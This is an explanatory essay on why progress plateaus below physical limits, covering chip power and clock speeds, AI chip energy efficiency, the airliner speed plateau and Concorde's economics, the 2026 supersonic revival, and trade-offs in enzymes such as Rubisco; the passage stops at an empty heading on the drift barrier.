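A computer chip contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, connected by wires. Each wire, along with the transistors it controls, stores a little charge. The chip represents a 1 by charging the wire to a voltage V and a 0 by draining it. If the wire has capacitance C (the charge it holds per volt), charging and draining it once turns CV² of energy into heat. A clock signal keeps the switches in step, and at f ticks per second the power is

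P = αCV²f

where C is now the capacitance of the whole chip and α is the fraction of it that switches on each tick, typically around a tenth.

Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so raising the clock speed usually means raising the voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, power grows with the cube of the clock speed, just as a ship's fuel use per day grows with the cube of its speed.

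For about thirty years, chipmakers avoided this problem by shrinking the transistors. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why this worked. Suppose every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30%, and the voltage falls by 30% too. The capacitance falls to 0.7 times its old value and V² to 0.49 times, while the clock can run 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Power is proportional to the product of all three, so each transistor uses 0.49 times as much power. It also takes up 0.49 times the area, so with this approach, called Dennard scaling, a chipmaker can fit twice as many transistors on the same chip and run them 43% faster with no extra heat.

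It ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. At room temperature, this leakage falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts between the "off" voltage and the threshold at which the transistor turns on. The threshold has to fall with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow, and lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by almost fifty. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with features one micrometer across to about 10% when features were a tenth of that size. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all modern chips.) A new transistor shape later reduced leakage greatly, but supply voltages have fallen only from a little over 1 volt in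 the mid-2000s to around 0.7 volts today.

If the voltage stays fixed, making transistors 30% shorter and narrower and running the clock 43% faster leaves each transistor using the same power in half the area, which doubles the heat per square centimeter. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 already gave off about 100 watts from roughly one square centimeter. Its clock ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion ticks per second, and Intel canceled a planned 4 GHz version in October 2004.

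Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978. By 2004 the Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), a clock speed 760 times as high. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the Pentium 4's clock speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2022, runs at 1.83 GHz, less than half the Pentium 4's clock speed.

### More processors instead of faster ones

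Transistors kept shrinking after the voltage stopped falling, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Because of the cube law, several slower cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power. A core with its clock and voltage both reduced by 20% uses 0.8³, or 51%, of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and can do 60% more work. Getting 60% more work from one core by raising its clock and voltage would take about four times the power. Intel and AMD both began selling desktop chips with two cores in 2005. The H100 has almost 17,000 small arithmetic units.

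Supercomputers show how much this achieved. The fastest in November 2004, IBM's Blue Gene/L, did about 71 trillion calculations per second, using processors that ran at only 700 megahertz to save power. El Capitan, the fastest in November 2024, did 1.7 quintillion, about 25,000 times as many, with clocks of around 2 gigahertz. El Capitan is bigger and uses more power, but energy efficiency also improved. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years since. Someone who correctly predicted in 2004 that clock speeds would level off, and concluded that computing power would too, would have underestimated computing power by a factor of thousands.

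The extra cores only help with work that can be divided. If a fraction s of a program has to run one step after another, the program can run at most 1/s times as fast, however many processors share the rest. A program that is 5% sequential can therefore speed up at most twentyfold. This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of processors can each compute a separate part of the result. AI therefore lost much less from the clock-speed plateau than software that has to run in sequence.

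### How far AI chips are from the limits

At full speed, the H100 does about 990 trillion multiplications or additions of 16-bit numbers per second and uses 700 watts. That is 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because each operation involves many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least 30 transistor switches, and that this count grows with the square of the number of bits. For 16-bit numbers, it would be about 480. If every switch erased one bit, the H100 would be using about 500,000 times the Landauer minimum.

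Most of this gap is out of reach for the present type of chip. Ho and colleagues estimated the design limit by adding up the lowest plausible energy for switching the transistors and charging the wires. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers, or about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is rough, with a one-standard-deviation range of 40 to 1,000 times. Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024, does about 2.25 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so the central estimate is about 130 times its efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach the central estimate about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s.

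### Why fast, reliable switching costs more than the minimum

Part of the extra energy protects against errors. Heat makes electrons jostle at random, and the chance that this pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is about

e^(−E/kT)

At Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2, the chance of failure is one half, so the bit stores nothing useful. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. If each could fail on every clock tick, limiting the chip to one error a year would require a failure chance of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ per transistor per tick. That takes an energy barrier of 64 kT, or 92 times Landauer's minimum. Ho and colleagues allow for a range of about 10 to 350 times the minimum.

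Chips also lose energy by charging their wires suddenly. When a transistor turns on, the whole supply voltage falls across its resistance, and half of CV² turns into heat, however small the resistance is. If the supply voltage rose gradually instead, over a time t much longer than the circuit's natural response time τ, the loss would be about CV²τ/t. If t were 100τ, the loss would be a fiftieth of that from sudden charging. The energy wasted is inversely proportional to the time taken, as in Esposito and colleagues' engines, with the voltage across the resistance corresponding to the temperature difference across the engine's wall. Andresen and Salamon (2025), in *The First Fifty Years of Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, call this "the cost of haste" and expect the same trade-off to matter for AI. Engineers know how to design chips that charge gradually, but Ho and colleagues leave such chips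 out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign. These chips would also be much slower, so a buyer would need many more of them to do the same work.

The wires probably now use more energy than the transistors. Their capacitance, about 2 picofarads per centimeter, has barely changed in over a decade. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometers of wire to charge for each transistor that switches. Charging and draining that much wire at 0.7 volts uses about 8,000 times Landauer's minimum. Moving data over longer distances takes far more energy. By the figures they cite, fetching a 16-bit number from the computer's main memory takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic done with it.

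Lowering the voltage would save energy, because the energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut that energy to a twelfth. But the transistors would be very slow, and because they leak for as long as a calculation lasts, they would leak more energy per calculation. In simulations of several circuits, total energy was lowest at around 0.2 volts. Below that, the extra leakage outweighs the saving. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in heat engines that leak heat, which become less efficient if they run too slowly. They compare it to a battery that loses its charge in about 100 days if left unused. Draining the battery in one day recovers nearly all the energy, but draining it over many years recovers almost none.

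Chips that can do many kinds of calculation also use more energy. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. The extra transistors control the work, move data and handle other number formats. A chip that did only one kind of calculation could leave many of them out, but its buyers couldn't use it for much else.

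### Why buyers don't pay for slower chips

Novikov's argument about nuclear power stations also applies to AI chips, because they cost much more to buy than to run. Ho and colleagues give the price of an H100 in 2023 as $30,000. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for five years costs about $3,000. If the owner could halve the clock speed and voltage, each operation would take a quarter of the energy. But doing the same work in the same time would then take two chips, and the total cost would rise from $33,000 to $60,750.

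By the rule for ships, the cheapest speed is the one at which energy costs are half the fixed costs. For an H100, they are a tenth. If the cube law held, the owner would save money by running the chip 70% faster, but it would use 3,500 watts, and removing that much heat from eight square centimeters of silicon is very difficult. Heat therefore limits the clock speed more than the electricity bill does. If an H100 cost $6,000, its present speed would be about the cheapest, and at any lower price its owner would save money by slowing it down, as the container lines did with their ships.

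## Why airliners stopped getting faster

For about thirty years, nearly every new generation of airliner was faster than the last. Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk about technologies that level off, lists the speeds in this table, except for Concorde's. The last column shows how long 5,550 kilometers, roughly the distance from New York to London, takes at each speed. (The early planes could not have flown it without stopping.)

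| Airliner | Entered service | Speed (km/h) | Hours for 5,550 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers G 24 | 1925 | 170 | 32.6 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 333 | 16.7 |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1949 | 480 | 11.6 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | nearly 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2,150 | 2.6 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | about 900 | 6.2 |

Between the G 24 and the 707, airliner speed doubled about every 13 years. At that rate, airliners in 2026 would fly at 38,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Instead, speeds in normal use have hardly changed since 1958. The 707's figure is higher than the 787's because it is close to the 707's maximum speed, and airlines usually flew the plane more slowly to save fuel.

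Boeing expected airliners to keep getting faster. In the 1960s it put its best engineers on the 2707, an airliner that would fly at about 2,900 km/h. According to Idle Words, the 747 was a stopgap until the 2707 arrived, and Boeing gave it a hump to make it easier to load once airlines switched it to carrying freight.

### How drag rises near the speed of sound

An aircraft has to push air aside and hold itself up, and both create drag. The drag from pushing air aside rises with speed, as it does for a ship, but the drag from holding the aircraft up falls, because a faster wing meets more air each second and doesn't have to push it down as hard. Total drag is therefore lowest at some speed in between.

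At an altitude of 11 kilometers, air is 30% as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft can fly 1.8 times as fast with the same lift and drag. Because the energy needed per kilometer depends on drag, flying faster this way takes little extra energy over the same distance. Piston engines and propellers work badly in such thin air, but jet engines work well. Much of the gain in speed up to the Boeing 707 came from flying higher with more powerful engines.

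At that altitude, sound travels at about 1,060 km/h. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound around it, so the 787 cruises at Mach 0.85. Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, and some of it can exceed the speed of sound when the aircraft is only at Mach 0.7 or 0.8. This air then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which wastes energy and can make the airflow separate from the wing. Drag starts to climb steeply, and by Mach 1 an aircraft shaped like an ordinary airliner may have twice as much or more.

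Sweeping the wings back delays the problem to a higher speed, because the shock depends mainly on the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at a right angle. The 707's wings are swept back 35 degrees, which reduces that part to 82% of the aircraft's speed. In theory, this much sweep would let a wing that had the problem at Mach 0.72 when straight reach Mach 0.88, but in practice designers get about half of that improvement.

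In the 1960s, Richard Whitcomb at NASA designed a wing with a flatter top that delayed the shock further. The design could have been used to make airliners faster, but airlines preferred efficiency. Manufacturers mostly used it to make wings thicker and less swept at the same speed, which made the wings lighter and saved fuel.

### Why supersonic wings give less lift for their drag

The drag on a wing is roughly proportional to

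C₀ + kC²

where C measures how hard the wing is lifting, C₀ covers friction and the other drag that would exist without lift, and k is the penalty for lifting. Lift divided by drag is largest when the two terms are equal, and the best ratio is

1 / (2√(kC₀))

Below the speed of sound, a long, narrow wing produces lift with little extra drag. The factor k, which measures this extra drag, is about 0.053 for the 747. Above the speed of sound, pressure waves can't travel ahead of the wing to divert the air, and the wing continually loses energy in shock waves. For a thin, flat wing at Mach number M, k is √(M² − 1)/4, which is 0.43 at Mach 2, about eight times the 747's figure. If C₀, the drag coefficient at zero lift, stayed the same, the best ratio of lift to drag would fall by the square root of eight, from the 747's 17 to about 6. Concorde's was about 7, helped by a slender triangular wing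 that stayed behind the shock wave from the nose.

Heat is another problem. When air comes to rest against an aircraft's nose, its absolute temperature rises by a factor of 1 + 0.2M², where M is the Mach number. The air at cruising altitude is at about −56 °C, so the nose reaches −25 °C at Mach 0.85, about 120 °C at Concorde's Mach 2, and 334 °C at Mach 3. Ordinary aluminum alloys weaken if they spend years much above 120 °C, which is why Concorde's designers stopped near Mach 2. The 2707, at Mach 2.7, would have needed titanium, which costs more and is harder to shape.

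### Concorde and the 747 in the Breguet equation

The Breguet range equation shows how far an aircraft can cruise on a given amount of fuel:

R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀/W₁)

V is the speed, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and c is the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end. The logarithm appears because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each tonne of fuel takes it further than the one before.

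The next table uses round figures for Concorde and a 747 of the 1970s. Landing weight includes a full load of passengers and some reserve fuel but no cargo.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed V (km/h) | 2,150 | 900 |
| Fuel per hour per unit of thrust, c | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7 | 17 |
| (V/c) × (L/D) | 12,500 km | 23,500 km |
| Fuel for 5,550 km, as a share of landing weight | 56% | 27% |
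| Landing weight | 104 tonnes | 222 tonnes |
| Fuel burned | 58 tonnes | 59 tonnes |
| Passengers | 100 | 360 |
| Fuel per passenger | 580 kg | 164 kg |

Concorde and the 747 burned almost the same amount of fuel, but the 747 carried 3.6 times as many people. Concorde's engines burned nearly twice as much fuel per hour for each unit of thrust, but the plane covered 2.4 times the distance in that hour, so its V/c was 29% better than the 747's. It still needed twice as much fuel per tonne because of its low lift-to-drag ratio, and it weighed 1.7 times as much per passenger because its narrow body left little room for seats. Real flights burned more fuel than the table shows, especially Concorde's, because the equation leaves out takeoff and climb.

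Concorde also had a short range. By the same equation, flying the 8,760 kilometers from London to Los Angeles would have taken 105 tonnes of fuel, but Concorde's tanks held about 96.

### What a saved hour is worth

Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the one before. Between New York and London, going from 170 to 340 km/h saves 16 hours, and going from 900 to 1,800 km/h saves three. Each doubling also costs more than the last, with a sharp increase at the speed of sound.

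A faster flight is worth buying if the traveler values the hours saved at more than the extra fare. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours instead of seven or eight, saving about eight hours on a return trip. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost about $8,000, more than thirty times the cheapest fare on the route. A traveler switching from the cheapest ticket paid about $970 for each hour saved, when the average American wage was around $12 an hour. A traveler switching from a first-class ticket at, say, $6,000 paid only $250 an hour, so Concorde's market was people who already bought the most expensive seats.

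Time on the ground makes the proportional saving smaller. If getting to the airport, waiting, and getting into the destination city take four hours, a supersonic plane cuts the journey from 11.5 hours to 7.5, a saving of 35%, compared with 53% for the flight alone. A small fleet also means few departures, and a traveler who would have to wait until evening for a supersonic flight might as well take a slower one at noon. Airlines also found other ways to please the same customers. British Airways began putting flat beds in business class in 2000, and a passenger who sleeps through an overnight flight has less reason to pay for a shorter one.

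Idle Words describes ordinary jets as good enough, since a traveler can already get anywhere in the world in about a day. That is partly right, but Concorde's passengers did pay a great deal to save a few hours. There were few of them, and they mostly wanted to fly between a few rich cities. A suitable route had to lie mostly over the sea, be no longer than about 7,000 kilometers, and have enough wealthy travelers to fill a hundred seats. British Airways and Air France tried Bahrain, Singapore, Rio de Janeiro and Caracas, among others, but New York was the main route that lasted.

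With so few routes, the cost of development was spread over few planes. Britain and France had spent at least £1.5 billion on Concorde by 1976. Airlines' options to buy it peaked at more than 70, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973 and others followed. Only the two countries' state-owned airlines ever flew it in regular service under their own names, with 14 planes between them. Development therefore cost over £100 million per plane in service. Spread over 200 planes, it would have been £7.5 million each. Boeing built 1,574 of the 747, which was supposed to be a stopgap.

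### Sonic booms and the ozone layer

Supersonic planes also disturb people on the ground. Shock waves from different parts of the plane merge on the way down into one at the nose and one at the tail, which people hear as a sonic boom. Concorde's boom raised the air pressure by only about two pounds per square foot, a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, but within a few thousandths of a second. The boom follows the plane for as long as it flies faster than sound.

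In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how well a city would tolerate sonic booms. Military aircraft made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, about seven a day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). The booms broke windows, and thousands of residents complained. In interviews near the end of the test, about three-quarters of people said they could learn to live with eight booms a day, and about a quarter said they could not.

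A majority in favor is less encouraging than it sounds, because a plane's boom reaches far more people than the plane carries. Concorde's boom covered a strip about 80 kilometers wide. A similar plane flying faster than sound for 3,500 kilometers between New York and Los Angeles would send its boom over 280,000 square kilometers. At the average population density of the mainland United States today, about 11 million people live in an area that size. If each of 100 passengers saved three hours and valued an hour at $300, the total benefit would be $90,000, or less than one cent for each person underneath. Most people would probably pay more than a cent to avoid being startled, so overland flights with a boom like Concorde's would do more harm than good even if every passenger were rich.

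The evidence of damage to the ozone layer was weaker. Nitric oxide in the exhaust takes an oxygen atom from ozone, gives it up to a loose oxygen atom, and is then free to destroy more ozone. In August 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners might halve the ozone layer. Better measurements of the reactions later in the decade made the predicted loss much smaller, and some models predicted a slight gain. The damage depends heavily on how high the planes fly and how many there are, though Idle Words presents it as established. Fourteen Concordes were too few to matter much.

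Congress cancelled funding for the 2707 in March 1971, before Johnston's paper came out, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. The FAA recounts its reasons in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). It wanted to protect people from sonic booms, but researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology to monitor and control booms was poor, so it banned supersonic speed rather than limiting the boom. In 1978 it extended the rule to planes approaching from abroad, whose booms were reaching the coast while the planes were still outside American territory.

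### How much of the plateau was regulation

Ordinary jets stay at Mach 0.85 because drag makes flying faster more expensive, and airlines have chosen not to pay for it. The ban doesn't explain this, since airlines have always been free to fly at Mach 0.95. In 2001 Boeing offered them the Sonic Cruiser, which would have been about 15% faster than other airliners. Airlines said they would rather save money, and in December 2002 Boeing dropped it in favor of a plane that flew at the usual speed and burned about 20% less fuel, which became the 787.

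Supersonic flight is harder to judge. The overland ban removed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and airlines could expect it when they dropped their options, because the FAA had proposed it in 1970. But it did not apply over the oceans. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey barred Concorde from Kennedy airport in 1976, but that ban ended in October 1977, and scheduled flights from London began the next month. The route stayed open until Concorde retired in 2003, and by then no manufacturer had built a successor. The Soviet Union had no such ban, and its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, flew overland from Moscow to Alma-Ata. It made only 55 passenger flights before the service ended in 1978, but this is weak evidence about demand, because the Tu-144 was also very noisy and unreliable.

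Without the ban, there would probably have been more supersonic planes for wealthy travelers, but most passengers would still be flying at about 900 km/h. The ban arguably held back supersonic planes by stopping companies from learning how to improve them. Early subsonic jets also burned a lot of fuel, and they improved because manufacturers kept selling new ones. But suppose sixty years of supersonic airliners had raised the lift-to-drag ratio from 7 to 9. By the Breguet equation, Concorde's fuel use across the Atlantic would have fallen by about a quarter. It would still have burned about two and a half times as much per passenger as the 747 of the 1970s, and subsonic planes have improved since then.

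### When the buyer wanted speed at any price

Air forces were willing to pay for much higher speeds. The XB-70 Valkyrie, an American bomber about as long as Concorde, reached Mach 3 in 1965. The SR-71 Blackbird, a spy plane, set a record of 3,530 km/h in 1976 that no other crewed jet has beaten. It was built mostly of titanium and burned a special fuel that could withstand the heat. The fuel leaked on the ground because the tank panels fitted tightly only after they had heated up and expanded in flight. The plane also relied on tankers to refuel it in the air.

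Demand for such aircraft did not last. The XB-70's designers had relied on its height and speed to protect it, but in 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at about 21 kilometers, roughly the XB-70's planned cruising height. Ballistic missiles could also reach their targets in half an hour without risking a crew. President Kennedy cancelled the bomber in 1961, before it had flown, and the Air Force finished only two, for research. The Air Force retired the SR-71 in 1990, when satellites could do much of its work and it cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Congress paid to bring a few back in 1995, but the Air Force stopped flying them for good within three years.

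Missiles and satellites travel several times faster than either plane. The military wanted fast aircraft to deliver bombs and take photographs, and it stopped paying for them once missiles and satellites did those jobs better.

### What kept improving

Airliners improved in other ways while their speed stayed the same. New jets in 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometer than new jets in 1968. Flying also became 39 times safer, going from about one death for every 350,000 passengers boarded worldwide between 1968 and 1977 to one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. In the United States, average domestic fares have fallen by roughly half since 1980, after inflation.

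Range also improved, which made some journeys faster. A 787 can fly about 14,000 kilometers without landing. Avoiding a stop to refuel or change planes can save two or three hours, about as much as crossing the Atlantic at twice the speed would, and it usually saves fuel as well.

### Supersonic revival in late 2026

On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The FAA published its proposed rule on July 2, 2026 and took comments until August 17, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). The agency aims to finish the rule by mid-2027. It would let a plane fly at any speed, provided its sonic boom raises the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of the increase from Concorde's boom.

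The FAA expects airlines to meet this limit at first by a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the colder air above, which bends the plane's shock waves upward. If the plane flies slowly enough, the waves turn back before they reach the ground, leaving only a low rumble. In still air, it must fly slower than the speed of sound at ground level, which is about 1,225 km/h, or Mach 1.15 at cruising altitude, and varies with the weather. Such a plane would save about 70 minutes between New York and Los Angeles compared with a 787. But it would fly just above the speed of sound, where drag is particularly high for the speed gained.

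To fly much faster over land, a plane would need a quieter boom. NASA's experimental X-59 has a very long, thin nose and a shape that keeps its shock waves from merging. It first flew faster than sound on June 5, 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet a week later. NASA plans to fly it over American towns and ask residents what they heard, as in the Oklahoma City experiment but with quieter booms. The proposed rule would still forbid quiet booms above the 0.11 limit, and the FAA says it needs more research before it can judge whether commercial planes could use the design. The UN's aviation agency does not expect to finish an international standard for quiet booms until 2031.

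Supersonic planes will also have to meet noise limits at airports, which the FAA has left for a later rule. The agency does not expect anyone to apply for approval of a new supersonic airliner based on the current rule alone. Since 1973 it has issued only four special permits for civil supersonic flights over the United States, one of them to the American company Boom Supersonic.

Boom is developing Overture, an airliner that would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 (about 1,800 km/h) and fly from New York to London in about three and a half hours, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026). Unlike Concorde, it would not use afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust for more thrust. Boom's small test plane, the XB-1, passed Mach 1 in January 2025 and demonstrated Mach cutoff two weeks later. Boom's target for Overture had been 2029,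 but Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, said in October 2026 that it would take longer. United has agreed to buy 15 if they meet its requirements, with an option on 35 more, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

On November 21, 2026, Boom fired the core of its engine for the first time. *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company will first use the same core in a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centers. It plans to deliver the first turbine in mid-2027. The aircraft engine still needs further development and certification.

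## Why living things stop short of physical limits

Airliners fly no faster than their buyers will pay for. In wild plants and animals, whether an improvement spreads depends instead on natural selection, which makes an inherited trait more common when its carriers leave more surviving offspring than others do. A mutation that makes an enzyme faster or a bone stronger may fail to spread because it makes something else worse or because its benefit is too small to matter. Some improvements would also require several changes at once, and some apparent waste is capacity that the animal needs only rarely.

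### Rubisco's trade-off between speed and accuracy

Nearly all the carbon in living things has passed through Rubisco, an enzyme (a protein that speeds up chemical reactions). Rubisco attaches carbon dioxide from the air to a five-carbon sugar, and the plant makes its other carbon compounds from the product. In a typical flowering plant, each active site on Rubisco does this about three times a second, whereas the enzymes that process sugar for energy typically carry out about 80 reactions a second.

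Rubisco also sometimes attaches oxygen by mistake instead of carbon dioxide, and the plant then uses energy to recover the carbon, a process called photorespiration. Biologists measure Rubisco's accuracy by its specificity, which is about 87 in flowering plants. Multiplying this by the ratio of carbon dioxide to oxygen around the enzyme gives the number of correct reactions for each mistake. The water inside a leaf's chloroplasts, where Rubisco works, contains roughly 8 micromoles of carbon dioxide per liter and 260 of oxygen. That gives 87 × 8/260, or about 2.7 correct reactions per mistake, so more than a quarter of all reactions are mistakes.

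In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews proposed that Rubisco is slow because it is accurate. The enzyme holds a sugar in a reactive form but has no pocket for carbon dioxide, so either carbon dioxide or oxygen can react with the sugar. To favor carbon dioxide, the enzyme has to fit the six-carbon product closely, which makes the reaction that forms it easier. But a closer fit also holds the product more tightly, so the product takes longer to split and leave. They concluded that each species' Rubisco might be nearly perfect for the conditions in which that species lives.

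Maize, sugarcane and other C4 plants provide some support for this. They pump carbon dioxide into the cells that contain Rubisco, so their Rubisco doesn't need to be as accurate as that of ordinary (C3) plants. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (Bouvier, Emms and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4 Rubisco averages 4.2 reactions a second, compared with 3.2 for C3 Rubisco, and has 12% lower specificity.

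Biologists have also looked for a much faster Rubisco in nature, without success. In *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*, De Pins, Malbranke and colleagues (2025) screened about 500 varieties, chosen to represent the 68,000 known sequences, and got usable rates for just over half of them. Their method underestimates rates, so they multiplied every result by 2.1. After this correction, none exceeded about 30 reactions a second at 30 °C. The fastest came mostly from microbes that live with little oxygen or that concentrate carbon dioxide. Because the correction factor is uncertain, the true maximum could be from about 24 to 40 reactions a second, still below the typical rate for sugar-processing enzymes.

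In *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* (2025), Prywes, Phillips and colleagues tested the trade-off by making 8,760 of the 8,835 possible versions of a bacterial Rubisco that differ from the original by one amino acid, the building block of proteins. They put each version into gut bacteria that could grow only if their Rubisco worked, and used each strain's growth to measure how good its enzyme was. About 72% of the mutations were harmful, and fewer than 0.14% seemed to help. When the team purified 11 of the apparent improvements, none was faster than the original. A few other mutants captured carbon dioxide up to about three times as readily, but the two the team could check in detail had lost speed in rough proportion.

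### How tight the trade-off is

Much of the earlier evidence for the trade-off was that, across species, faster Rubiscos tended to be less accurate or worse at capturing carbon dioxide. Such correlations can mislead, because related species inherit similar enzymes. Suppose one ancestor happened to have a fast, inaccurate Rubisco and another a slow, accurate one, and each has fifty living descendants. A graph of all hundred species would show a strong trade-off, although it would rest on only two independent cases. Bouvier and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry in 137 flowering plants and found that ancestry was a bigger constraint than all the trade-offs together. The strongest remaining trade-off, between speed and the ability to capture carbon dioxide when it is scarce, accounted for only 21–37% of the variation.

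Rubisco seems to be still getting both faster and more accurate, though extremely slowly, which it could not do if it were already on the trade-off frontier. *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* (Bouvier, Emms and Kelly, 2024) estimates that since the last common ancestor of flowering plants, about 160 million years ago, the enzyme's speed has risen from 2.6 to 3.4 reactions a second and its specificity from 81 to 87. These estimates come from a rather weak statistical relationship. The main part of the enzyme changes by one amino acid every 7.2 million years, and at the estimated rate its speed would take about 350 million years to double.

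Some groups also seem to face a different trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants* describes Rubiscos from red algae and their relatives that are highly accurate with less loss of speed. In September 2026, *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*, by Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues, reported two engineered versions of a bacterial Rubisco that react less efficiently with oxygen, one of which is also faster than the original. The original is a type adapted mainly to places with little oxygen, where Rubisco rarely reacts with oxygen by mistake, so it had probably never been under much pressure to avoid doing so.

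The trade-off is therefore real but weaker than it looked in 2006. Chemistry may well keep natural Rubiscos below about 30 reactions a second, but it doesn't explain why wheat Rubisco carries out only about three.

### Bodies along a line or a triangle

Trade-offs may also explain why animals vary in fewer ways than they could. Darwin's finches use their beaks to crack seeds and to pick up insects, and no beak is best for both. *Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space* (Shoval et al., 2012) proves a theorem about such trade-offs. It treats each measurement of an animal, such as the length or depth of its beak, as a coordinate, so that each species is a point. Each task has a best point, called an archetype, and performance at that task gets worse with distance from it.

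When species have two tasks, selection should push them onto the line between the two archetypes, because any species off the line could do both tasks better by moving straight onto it. For example, if the archetypes are 10 units apart, a species halfway between them but 3 units to one side of the line is 5.8 units from each. On the line, it would be only 5 units from each. How much each task matters determines only where along the line a species ends up. With three tasks the line becomes a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron, even if biologists measure a hundred traits. Shoval and colleagues found such shapes in published data, including measurements of Darwin's finches.

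The theorem depends on its assumptions, especially that performance falls off with distance in the same way for every task. The data are harder to interpret. Pim Edelaar objected in 2013 that Shoval and colleagues had treated related measurements as independent, and they replied that year that the pattern held up in statistical tests that don't assume independence. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* notes that shared ancestry can still distort the usual test, which compares the real data with randomly shuffled data, and that a later algorithm corrects for this. A line could also appear because the same genes lengthen or shorten two bones together. Even a genuine triangle shows only that the species are on the frontier of bodies open to them, not how much better a different kind of body could do.

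### Improvements that are worth too little

Most enzymes are less constrained than Rubisco but are still far from the theoretical limit. An enzyme can't convert molecules faster than they reach it. At a concentration of 10 micromoles per liter, small molecules reach an enzyme's active site about 1,000 to 10,000 times a second. Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The moderately efficient enzyme*, collected published measurements of several thousand enzymes. At that concentration, the typical enzyme converts about one molecule a second. Even with an unlimited supply of molecules, it converts only about 10 a second. The theoretical limit with unlimited supply is one million to ten million a second, according to BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*.

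One explanation is that a faster enzyme would barely benefit the organism. In a simple model, each step in a chain of reactions acts as a resistance, and doubling an enzyme's speed halves the resistance of its step. In a chain of ten equal steps, doubling the speed of one enzyme raises the chain's output by 5%. If that enzyme is already a hundred times as fast as the others, doubling its speed raises output by only 0.06%.

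If weak selection keeps enzymes slow, enzymes that process more material should be faster, and they are. The median is 79 reactions a second for enzymes that process sugar for energy and 2.5 for those of "secondary" metabolism, which makes things like pigments and toxins. The two groups also do different chemistry, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Bar-Even and colleagues found that small molecules are harder for enzymes to hold, and that attaching a larger chemical group helps. They concluded that weak selection and chemistry both play a part. The review *How far can you go?* puts more weight on selection. It finds no obvious chemical reason why almost any enzyme couldn't reach the limit, and suggests that most had too little pressure to improve or got stuck where no single mutation helps.

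### The drift barrier

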